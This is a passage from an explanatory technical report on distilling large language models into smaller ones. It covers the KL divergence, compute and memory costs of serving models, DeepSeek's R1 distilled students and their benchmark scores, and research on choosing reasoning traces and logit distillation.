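# Distilling frontier AI models into smaller ones: what it transfers, what it saves and whether it speeds progress

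## What distillation is and what it costs to run a language model

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original and still common case, the teacher is large and expensive to run, the student is small, and the developer gives up some ability in exchange for a lower cost per use. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Gemma 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the language models whose developers rely on distillation. The practice has also led to disputes between companies. *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and later Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling their models.

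### How a language model produces text and learns to

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, tens of thousands of entries or more. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

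pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary holds only "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

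The training text already contains the next token, and the cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicted it. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the text continues with "Canberra" and 1.35 if it continues with "Sydney". Training repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The first and longest stage, pretraining, does this on a vast body of general text.

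Two further stages usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same loss to a much smaller collection of good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't use example answers. The model attempts a task and receives a reward for success, and training makes the rewarded behavior more probable. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The reward often comes from a verifier, a check outside the model such as a known answer or a test suite. Reasoning models write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer.

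The stages of training can differ enormously in cost. DeepSeek (2024), the Chinese developer, reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model, another 119,000 to extend it to longer texts, and only 5,000 for the fine-tuning and RL afterwards. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total came to $5.576 million. This total is a poor guide to what it cost to create V3's reasoning ability, because part of that ability was distilled from DeepSeek's R1 series and the total covers only V3's own training, not the research that preceded it.

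### Measuring the distance between teacher and student

Ordinary text gives one correct token at each position, while a teacher can give a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To train on those probabilities, a developer needs a measure of how far the student's distribution lies from the teacher's. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It also changes when P and Q swap places, which matters whenever the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. For example, after the text "She opened the", suppose the teacher gives "door" and "window" equal probability and "Tuesday" almost none. One student spreads its probability evenly over all three tokens, and another puts almost all of it on "door".

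| | "door" | "window" | "Tuesday" | KL(teacher‖student) | KL(student‖teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Even student | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Narrow student | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The forward direction, KL(teacher‖student), weights each token by the teacher's probability. The narrow student does worse on it because it gives too little probability to "window", which the teacher would choose half the time. The reverse direction, KL(student‖teacher), weights each token by the student's own probability. The even student does worse on this one because it would write "Tuesday" a third of the time. Forward KL therefore pushes a limited student to cover everything the teacher might write, which leads it to produce some nonsense, while reverse KL pushes it to write only what is probable under the teacher, which makes its output less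 varied.

Many papers describe the forward version as a cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. The two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which does not depend on the student, so they train the same student, as Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also note in *Distillation Scaling Laws*.

### The arithmetic of training and use

Running a model of N parameters on one token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, since each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter affected the loss and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, which runs the model. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the estimates for running and training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and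 *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of six.

By these rules, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion operations per token and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion. The rules also imply that use has taken as many operations as training once a model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it saw in training. Popular models do reach this point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates that the cumulative cost of use is comparable to the initial training cost, and in some cases higher.

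The 2N rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the network that uses information from earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were about a thousand tokens long, which is short relative to the width of their models. Erdil adds a term for attention that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Without that term, the 2N rule understates the compute needed for a token late in a long reasoning trace.

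Both rules need a further correction for mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, which are the ones used for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 8 of its 256 selectable experts for each token, so only 37 billion parameters are active. It needs about 74 billion operations per token, and its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have required 18 times as many.

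### Why memory matters as well

A chip can't multiply by a parameter until it has fetched that parameter from memory, and the fetching is often the slower of the two. In Erdil's simplest case, one chip serving a batch of requests at once, the time per token is whichever is larger of

- the size of the model in bytes, divided by the speed of the memory, or
- 2N times the number of requests in the batch, divided by the chip's arithmetic speed.

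Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Erdil estimates that an NVIDIA H100 chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its entire 80 gigabytes of memory, so reading this model takes roughly 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes under 0.02 milliseconds on a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. Providers reduce this idle time by batching requests, so that the chip reads the parameters once for many requests. On these figures, reading and arithmetic take equal time at around 300 requests per batch.

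Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less than their active parameter counts suggest, because different requests use different experts. Each token uses 1 in 32 of V3's selectable experts. If the choices were independent and uniform, as Erdil's formula assumes, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64% of them and a batch of 128 about 98%. The provider needs enough memory for all 671 billion parameters and, with large batches, reads nearly all of them at every step, even though each token uses only 37 billion.

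Each request also needs its own key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens so far. The cache grows with the text, and requests with different texts cannot share it. A long reasoning trace is therefore expensive both because it has many tokens and because generating each one requires reading a large cache from memory.

For these reasons, serving cost, meaning the computing power, memory and money needed to run a trained model for its users, does not fall in strict proportion to the model's size. Erdil cites 2024 figures for Fireworks, a company that hosts open models: about 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B, at 400 tokens a second, and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B, at 150 tokens a second. The smaller model has about a ninth of the parameters but cost a bit more than a fifth as much. These prices include the seller's margin, so they only roughly indicate the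 underlying cost. Still, an estimate of the saving based on parameter counts alone will probably be too high.

### Distillation and its neighbors

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by quantizing or pruning it. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which halves the amount of memory to read and leaves the network's structure unchanged. Pruning removes parameters that seem to contribute little, or sets them to zero. Both methods require access to the large model's parameters. Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, and it trains a separate model that can differ in size and design.

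The distillation method depends on what kind of output the developer can get from the teacher. If the teacher's full probabilities are available, the student can learn to match them at every token, which is called logit distillation. If only text is available, the developer fine-tunes the student on that text. This is called trace distillation, whether the text is final answers or reasoning traces. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

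Trace distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary fine-tuning because the algorithm is the same. A developer can run the same program with the same loss whether the training solutions were written by human mathematicians or by a teacher model. A teacher model can write millions of solutions on demand, but the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes unless somebody filters them out.

### Where the idea came from

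In 2006, the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of separate models, which were too big and slow for search engines, handheld computers or hearing aids. *Model compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) addressed this by compressing the ensemble into a smaller, faster model.

The name and the best-known form come from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that much of what a model has learned lies in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far greater one than of passing for a carrot. Ordinary labels contain none of this, and when the teacher is very confident the probabilities are too close to zero to affect the loss. So they divided the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

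pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 2 the three Australian cities go from 70.5%, 26% and 3.5% to about 55%, 33% and 12%, and the ranking of the wrong answers becomes easier to learn from. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 for use. Where correct labels exist, a weighted sum combines both targets:

loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy with the correct label + λ × T² × cross-entropy with the teacher's softened probabilities

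Here λ sets the weight of the teacher. Softening shrinks the teacher's influence on the parameters by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² offsets this.

Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another version of the experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected its general tendency to answer "3" too rarely. They chose the size of that correction to suit the test results, so the figure is somewhat flattering. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

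The temperature has mattered less for language. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at T = 1, which means no softening, and so did Kim and Rush (2016) in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. That paper brought distillation to machine translation and made a change that proved more important. Kim and Rush reasoned that matching the teacher word by word doesn't capture the probabilities it assigns to whole sentences, and that there are far too many possible sentences to compare them all. So they had the teacher translate the training set, kept its highest-scoring translation of each sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if humans had written them.

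This approximation worked even though, for German to English, the chosen sentence held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. The student scored 4.2 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, than the same network without distillation when both took the most probable word at each step. It also ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality, partly because it was smaller and partly because it did not need the teacher's slow search over candidate sentences. Pruning the student as well left it with 13 times fewer parameters than the teacher and caused a further small loss in quality. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, still describes the procedure as the same two steps, generating and then training. DeepSeek used this procedure for its R1 distilled models, with reasoning traces in place of translations.

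### Two claims about distillation and progress

Logit distillation reaches its lowest possible loss when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and that loss does not reward the student for being right where the teacher is wrong. This is the basis for the claim that distillation only compresses, moving existing ability into a cheaper model, and that new ability has to come from elsewhere, such as larger pretraining runs or RL. Distillation would then contribute to catch-up progress (reaching an existing level of ability with less compute) but never to frontier progress (reaching a level that no model had before). However, "compress" describes recent practice badly. Hugging Face reports that many frontier developers in 2026 train separate specialists with RL, in mathematics or coding for example, and distill them into one model of the same size.

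The other claim, that distillation frees computing power for new progress, rests on the 2N rule. If an 8-billion-parameter student can replace a 70-billion-parameter teacher, each token needs 16 billion operations instead of 140 billion. The developer can use the spare chips for experiments, RL rollouts or training the next teacher. Distillation could then speed up frontier progress even if no student ever surpassed its teacher. But the student must be good enough to replace the teacher in real use, and the extra use that follows a fall in price (the rebound) must not take up all the computing power saved.

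## Training a small model on a large model's written reasoning

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and six smaller models distilled from it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed paper published that September, describes the distillation method in its supplement. DeepSeek used plain trace distillation and filtered out bad solutions before training the students.

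### How DeepSeek made the training set

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, the pretrained model behind V3, and applied RL to it directly. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved difficult problems, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. So DeepSeek collected R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions to a few thousand prompts. V3 polished the wording, people checked it, and DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the edited solutions. DeepSeek then ran a first stage of RL and used the resulting model as the teacher, which wrote the students' reasoning traces before R1 itself was finished.

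From there the procedure had five steps:

1. DeepSeek collected prompts in mathematics, programming, science and logic, with a reference answer or a test for each.
2. The teacher answered each prompt several times.
3. A verifier graded the answers. Where no fixed rule could do this, V3 compared the answer with the reference. DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling.
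4. DeepSeek removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.
5. It added samples that need little reasoning, such as writing, translation and factual questions, partly from V3's own fine-tuning data. For some of these V3 wrote a short chain of reasoning first, but a greeting such as "hello" got none.

The finished set had 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

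| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |

The general samples make up 22% of the set but only 6% of the text, because they are short. Nearly all the text used to train the students was mathematics or code.

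DeepSeek also used these samples to train R1 itself, fine-tuning V3-Base on them and then running a second stage of RL. Each student therefore has the same fine-tuning data as R1, but it started from a different base model and did not get the second stage of RL.

### The six students and their scores

DeepSeek fine-tuned four models from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained each for two to three epochs (passes through the data), in batches of 64 samples of up to 32,768 tokens each. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, initially ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest model to 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest, and fell to a tenth of its initial value by the end of training. DeepSeek did not apply RL to the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

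Papers on this method often use the same four tests. AIME is an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at PhD level. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. The scores below are pass@1, the percentage accuracy of a single attempt.

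| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 70B student | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 8B student | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
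| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o, a far more expensive model that does not write long reasoning traces, on both mathematics tests but scored far lower on science and code.

The same pattern appears when the students are compared with R1. On AIME, the 32B student reached 91% of R1's score and the 7B student 70%. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 87% and 57%. Raw GPQA scores overstate how much the students retained, because guessing among four options earns 25%. After subtracting that, the 32B student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, the 7B student 52% and the 1.5B student 19%. The shortage of science traces may explain part of the loss on GPQA, but code made up more than a third of the training text, so a shortage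 of data can't explain the loss on LiveCodeBench.

The choice of starting model mattered about as much as its size. The 14B Qwen student matched the 70B Llama student on AIME, though the Llama student scored clearly higher on GPQA.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) measured lower scores for the 7B student than DeepSeek reported. In *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open datasets of reasoning traces, they got 51.3% on AIME 2024 and 33.2% on GPQA, compared with DeepSeek's 55.5% and 49.1%. Differences in test settings can evidently move a GPQA score by 16 points, so comparisons between papers need caution. They also tested the student on AIME 2025, which was held after its release, and it scored 38.0%. DeepSeek reports 75% for R1 on that exam, five points below its score on the 2024 exam. The 7B student's result on the older exam probably overstates how well it handles new problems.

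### Distillation against RL on the same model

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could reach the same level through RL, without a teacher. It trained the 32B Qwen model on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the model made over five million attempts. If these attempts were as long on average as the teacher's traces, they contained more than six times as much text as the distillation set.

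| Training of the 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation only | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The distilled model outscored the one trained with RL alone on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. The RL-only model roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team, which scored 50.0% on AIME.

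This was a single run of one RL recipe, so 47.0% may not be the best RL can do at this size. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training the teacher, which gained its ability through RL on a model with 671 billion parameters, so it applies only to a developer that already has a strong teacher. A developer without one has to run RL itself, and in DeepSeek's experience RL works better on large models. Its early attempts with a 7B model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL.

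A developer that has a teacher can also combine features of both methods through on-policy distillation.

### What the training cost

DeepSeek reports 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, or $294,000 at $2 an hour:

- 101,000 for R1-Zero
- 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data
- 41,000 for R1 itself

The $294,000 is in addition to the roughly $6 million DeepSeek had already spent on V3-Base, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

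The list has no entry for training the students, but the 6ND rule gives an estimate. Assume that the students' tokenizers split the text much as DeepSeek's did, so that the average sample is still 5,355 tokens long. The whole set is then 4.3 billion tokens, and two to three epochs make 8.6 to 12.9 billion. For the 32B student:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × (8.6 to 12.9) × 10⁹ ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ operations

V3's pretraining achieved about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU-hour. At that rate, training would have taken 1,300 to 2,000 GPU-hours for the 32B student, 300 to 440 for the 7B student, and 5,500 to 8,300 for all six students together.

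A real training run suggests these figures are too low. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32B Qwen model on 59,000 traces in 394 GPU-hours. At the same rate per sample, DeepSeek's 805,000 samples would take about 5,400 GPU-hours for the 32B student alone, though the two runs may differ in trace length and number of epochs. The 6ND rule also leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute for long traces, and a short fine-tuning run rarely uses its chips as efficiently as a large pretraining run. The 32B student therefore probably cost between $3,000 and $11,000.

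Even the higher figure is about 0.2% of the GPU-hours that went into V3 and R1. The students needed so little compute because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher, and Alibaba or Meta had already pretrained the students. A company that must pretrain the student itself needs much more.

The estimate also depends on the length of the teacher's answers. *Compress-Distill* (2026) used two teachers on the same questions. On a set of algebra problems, Qwen3.5-397B's correct answers averaged 3,427 tokens and gpt-oss-120B's averaged 1,166, so training on the longer ones takes about three times as much compute per sample.

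### What makes a good set of traces

DeepSeek did not publish its 800,000 samples, so other groups built their own sets and tested which properties matter.

Difficulty has the most consistent support as a criterion for choosing training questions. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answer them and cut the pool to 1,000. They removed badly formatted samples and every question that a 7B or a 32B Qwen model could solve, then drew from 50 subject areas, favoring long reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting dataset, s1K, took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2024. It scored 36.7% when trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool and 26.7% when trained on 1,000 chosen only for subject variety.

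In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept 817 problems out of tens of millions, again by discarding problems that strong models solved too easily. In one of their experiments, R1 wrote solutions to three sets of 500 problems. The student trained on the hardest set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, 16 points more than the one trained on the easiest. The hardest set consisted of past AIME problems, so some of that gain may come from practice with the exam's format. However, the same student also scored highest of the three on MATH-500.

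Guha and colleagues ran the most systematic tests, with over 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one choice in the pipeline, produced 31,600 samples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The best filter for code kept the questions that a language model rated hardest, and the best for mathematics kept those that drew the longest answers. These filters raised the average by 4 to 6 points over random selection.

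*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) does this kind of selection by identifying hard examples from the first 100 tokens of a trace, so the teacher doesn't have to finish traces that the developer will discard. The gain over earlier selection methods was at most 1.7%, but the procedure used 91% fewer tokens.

The evidence on variety is mixed. Guha and colleagues got their best results with one or two sources of questions per subject, and mixing 16 sources of code questions instead of two lowered the average score from 41.3 to 36.4. But they added sources from best to worst, so the broader mixtures also contained worse questions. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compared its own 500,000 samples with the 1.2 million in the final OpenThoughts set, and the smaller set gave better results on three of four benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the OpenThoughts questions covering too few topics. Variety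 of answers can partly replace variety of questions. Guha and colleagues found that collecting 16 answers from the teacher to each question worked about as well as adding new questions, so a developer can enlarge a set 16-fold without finding more questions.

### A better model can be a worse teacher

Guha and colleagues tried three teachers on the same questions. A student trained on traces from QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from the Qwen team, did better than one trained on R1's, even though R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering-entrance problems.

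| Teacher | Student's average, code questions | Student's average, math questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

QwQ's student did better on average, but not on every test. When the training questions were about math, it scored 7 points higher in mathematics but 4 points lower in code. QwQ's overall lead may be partly because it belongs to the same family as the student, whose parameters then need less adjustment to make QwQ's text probable, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The results do show that a developer can't pick the best teacher from a leaderboard and has to train small students to compare the candidates.

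### Whether wrong traces hurt

DeepSeek discarded every incorrect answer to a reasoning prompt, but this kind of filtering showed no benefit in several later experiments. Only 53.6% of the traces in s1K are correct according to its automatic grader. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to math questions and cut them to 31,600 in different ways. Student models trained on a random half averaged 41.6, compared with 40.0 for those trained on answers that a GPT model had checked. In no subject did any filter clearly improve on keeping every answer.

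Two papers from 2026 report similar results. In *Stepwise-Querying*, students trained on unfiltered traces outperformed those trained only on traces with correct answers. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* trained some students only on traces with wrong final answers, and they were still competitive with students trained only on traces with correct ones.

Two mechanisms probably contribute. Fine-tuning computes the loss over every token, and the final answer is only a handful of the tokens in a 6,000-token solution. The rest can contain a sensible plan, sound algebra and useful checks even if one mistake makes the answer wrong. Filtering for correctness also removes hard questions more often than easy ones, because the teacher gets them wrong more often, and hard questions are the most useful for training.

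The order of the steps matters more than whether the answer is correct. *Stepwise-Querying* cites a 2025 experiment in which deleting or shuffling steps harmed students more than wrong answers did. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five grades by how well they explained and checked each step. A student trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the worst.

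Errors can still matter. *Stepwise-Querying* also cites Lippmann and Yang (2025), whose student models improved on their base models after training on traces with wrong answers but improved more with correct ones. Filtering out wrong answers is worthwhile if it has no drawbacks, but it does not seem worth throwing away half the data or all the hard problems.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

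The s1 and LIMO results led to a strong claim about where reasoning ability comes from. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that if 1,000 examples are enough, the ability must already be latent in the pretrained parameters, and fine-tuning only brings it out. Ye and colleagues and Muennighoff and colleagues say much the same. On this view, trace distillation transfers very little and instead gets the student to use abilities it already has.

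Several groups fine-tuned versions of the same 32B Qwen model, so their results can be roughly compared. The scores come from DeepSeek, Muennighoff and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues.

| Training set | Samples | Teacher | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 0 | | 16.5 or 26.7 |
| LIMO | 817 | R1, other models and people | 57.1 |
| s1K | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | 50.0 |
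| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 |
| Bespoke | 17,000 | R1 | 63.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | R1 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek | 800,000 | R1's intermediate checkpoint | 72.6 |

The first row has two values because two groups measured the same model and got results ten points apart. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in this column mean little. The best-known argument for small training sets has the same problem. Muennighoff and colleagues scored 53.3% with their full pool of 59,000 samples and 50.0% with 1,000, and concluded that the extra data brought no substantial gain. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 20, so the result is also compatible with a large benefit.

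Still, from a starting point of 26.7%, s1K's 1,000 examples produced about half the improvement that DeepSeek got from 800 times as many. The other half took far more data, a better teacher, or both. Careful selection may not be essential, since *NaturalThoughts* matched s1K and beat LIMO with 1,000 random examples from its own pool.

Smaller students need many more examples. Guha and colleagues report that the 17,000 Bespoke traces that took a 32B model to 63.3% took a 7B model only to 14.3%. Their later sets brought 7B students to 29.3% with 114,000 samples, 60.7% with about a million and 69.0% with 1.2 million. The recipe also improved between sets, so the gains didn't come from quantity alone. But scores also rose with the size of the set when the recipe was fixed, over the range they tested, from 316 to 31,600 samples. *NaturalThoughts* found smaller gains for a 7B student, 0.4 to 3.4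 points depending on the benchmark, when the set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 long traces.

Much of the remaining variation in results comes from the base model's pretraining. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 samples. The two models have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the older one's pretraining data contained less and poorer mathematics and code. The older model scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH-500, while the newer one scored 57.1% and 94.8%. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) also found that among models with under a billion parameters, those with stronger pretraining reasoned better after identical fine-tuning.

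This doesn't show what the newer model had learned beforehand. It may have been trained on more mathematics, or on reasoning traces from other models, in which case part of the distillation happened before fine-tuning. The second is a real possibility, since DeepSeek says that it deliberately added no synthetic data to V3-Base's pretraining, but that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

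One experiment separates the two explanations. DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, whose pretraining can't have included traces from reasoning models because it came out in August 2024, a month before the first such model, OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. A model can therefore develop useful reasoning from mathematical text and trial and error alone. The RL-trained model still scored far below DeepSeek's 7B student, which reached 55.5% on AIME 2024 but started from a newer base model.

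The claim that a thousand examples suffice therefore holds only for some models. A small set brings out long, self-checking reasoning at almost no training cost in a 32B model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, but not in a 7B model or one with weak pretraining. Even small sets are expensive to assemble. Ye and colleagues used R1 and its 32B student to screen candidate problems, and their figure of 817 examples doesn't reflect the cost of that screening.

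### How the 2025 scores compare now

Other students overtook DeepSeek's within months. By June 2025, Guha and colleagues had trained a 7B model on their full dataset using fine-tuning alone. It scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, about the same as DeepSeek's 14B student, and beat DeepSeek's 7B student by an average of 12.4 points across 12 benchmarks. Part of that lead comes from the low GPQA score they measured for DeepSeek's 7B model.

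DeepSeek's 2025 scores are hard to compare exactly with those of small models from late 2026 because the tests have changed. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, for example, uses AIME 2026 and a newer version of LiveCodeBench. Research on trace sets has also moved beyond exam problems. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the OpenThoughts project to agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. DeepSeek's scores are still good evidence about how distillation compares with RL and how its results vary with model size, but they are out of date as a measure of what a 7B or 32B model can do.

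## Training on the teacher's probabilities, and when that beats training from scratch

DeepSeek's students were cheap to train because Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained them. Logit distillation can also replace ordinary pretraining. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token of a large body of text, so the developer must own the teacher or be able to run an open one. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small language models. The alternative is direct training, in which the student learns from the text alone.

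### What one token teaches

The loss is Hinton and colleagues' weighted sum of two terms, one for matching the teacher's probabilities, which has weight λ, and one for predicting the actual next token. Pure distillation sets λ = 1, which removes the second term.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the", and only four tokens can come next. An untrained student gives each of them a probability of 25%. With a cross-entropy loss, training pushes the student's logit for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. In direct training, the target is 1 for the actual token and 0 for the others.

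| Next token | Teacher's probability | Push if the text continues with "mug" | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 0.50 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| "mug" | 0.30 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| "sink" | 0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| "thermos" | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

If the text says "mug", direct training lowers "cup", the most likely token, by as much as it lowers "thermos". Over many occurrences of the sentence, these pushes would average to the values in the last column, provided the teacher's probabilities match the real frequencies. But the push on "cup" from a single occurrence has a standard deviation of 0.5, twice its average, and reducing the error to 0.05 would take 100 occurrences. A long passage rarely occurs even twice. The teacher provides an estimate of the average from a single occurrence because it has already learned from many similar passages.

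The example also shows a weakness of training on the teacher's probabilities. If the real frequency of "sink" were 30%, the student would eventually learn that from enough text, but the teacher would keep assigning the word 15%.

Noise reduction is one proposed explanation for why distillation works, but Busbridge and colleagues say there is no consensus. In their tests, T = 1 worked best. They attribute this to sentences usually having many valid continuations, so the teacher's unmodified probabilities already contain the information that softening was meant to bring out. The loss barely changed for any λ above 0.5, except that weak teachers worked better with more weight on the actual text. The direction of the KL divergence made a large difference. With a 1.82B teacher and a 546M student, forward KL gave a loss of 2.42 and reverse KL gave 2.70. This fits the purpose of pretraining, since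 a model that leaves out plausible continuations does badly on varied text.

### Storing only the most probable tokens

A developer can run the teacher during the student's training or save its probabilities beforehand. Saving them makes sense if several students will use them, but storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a huge amount of space. With a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and four bytes per probability, each token of text needs 129 kilobytes. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that about 2 trillion tokens would fill 260 petabytes, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. Google's Gemma 2 models have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so each token of text would need about a megabyte.

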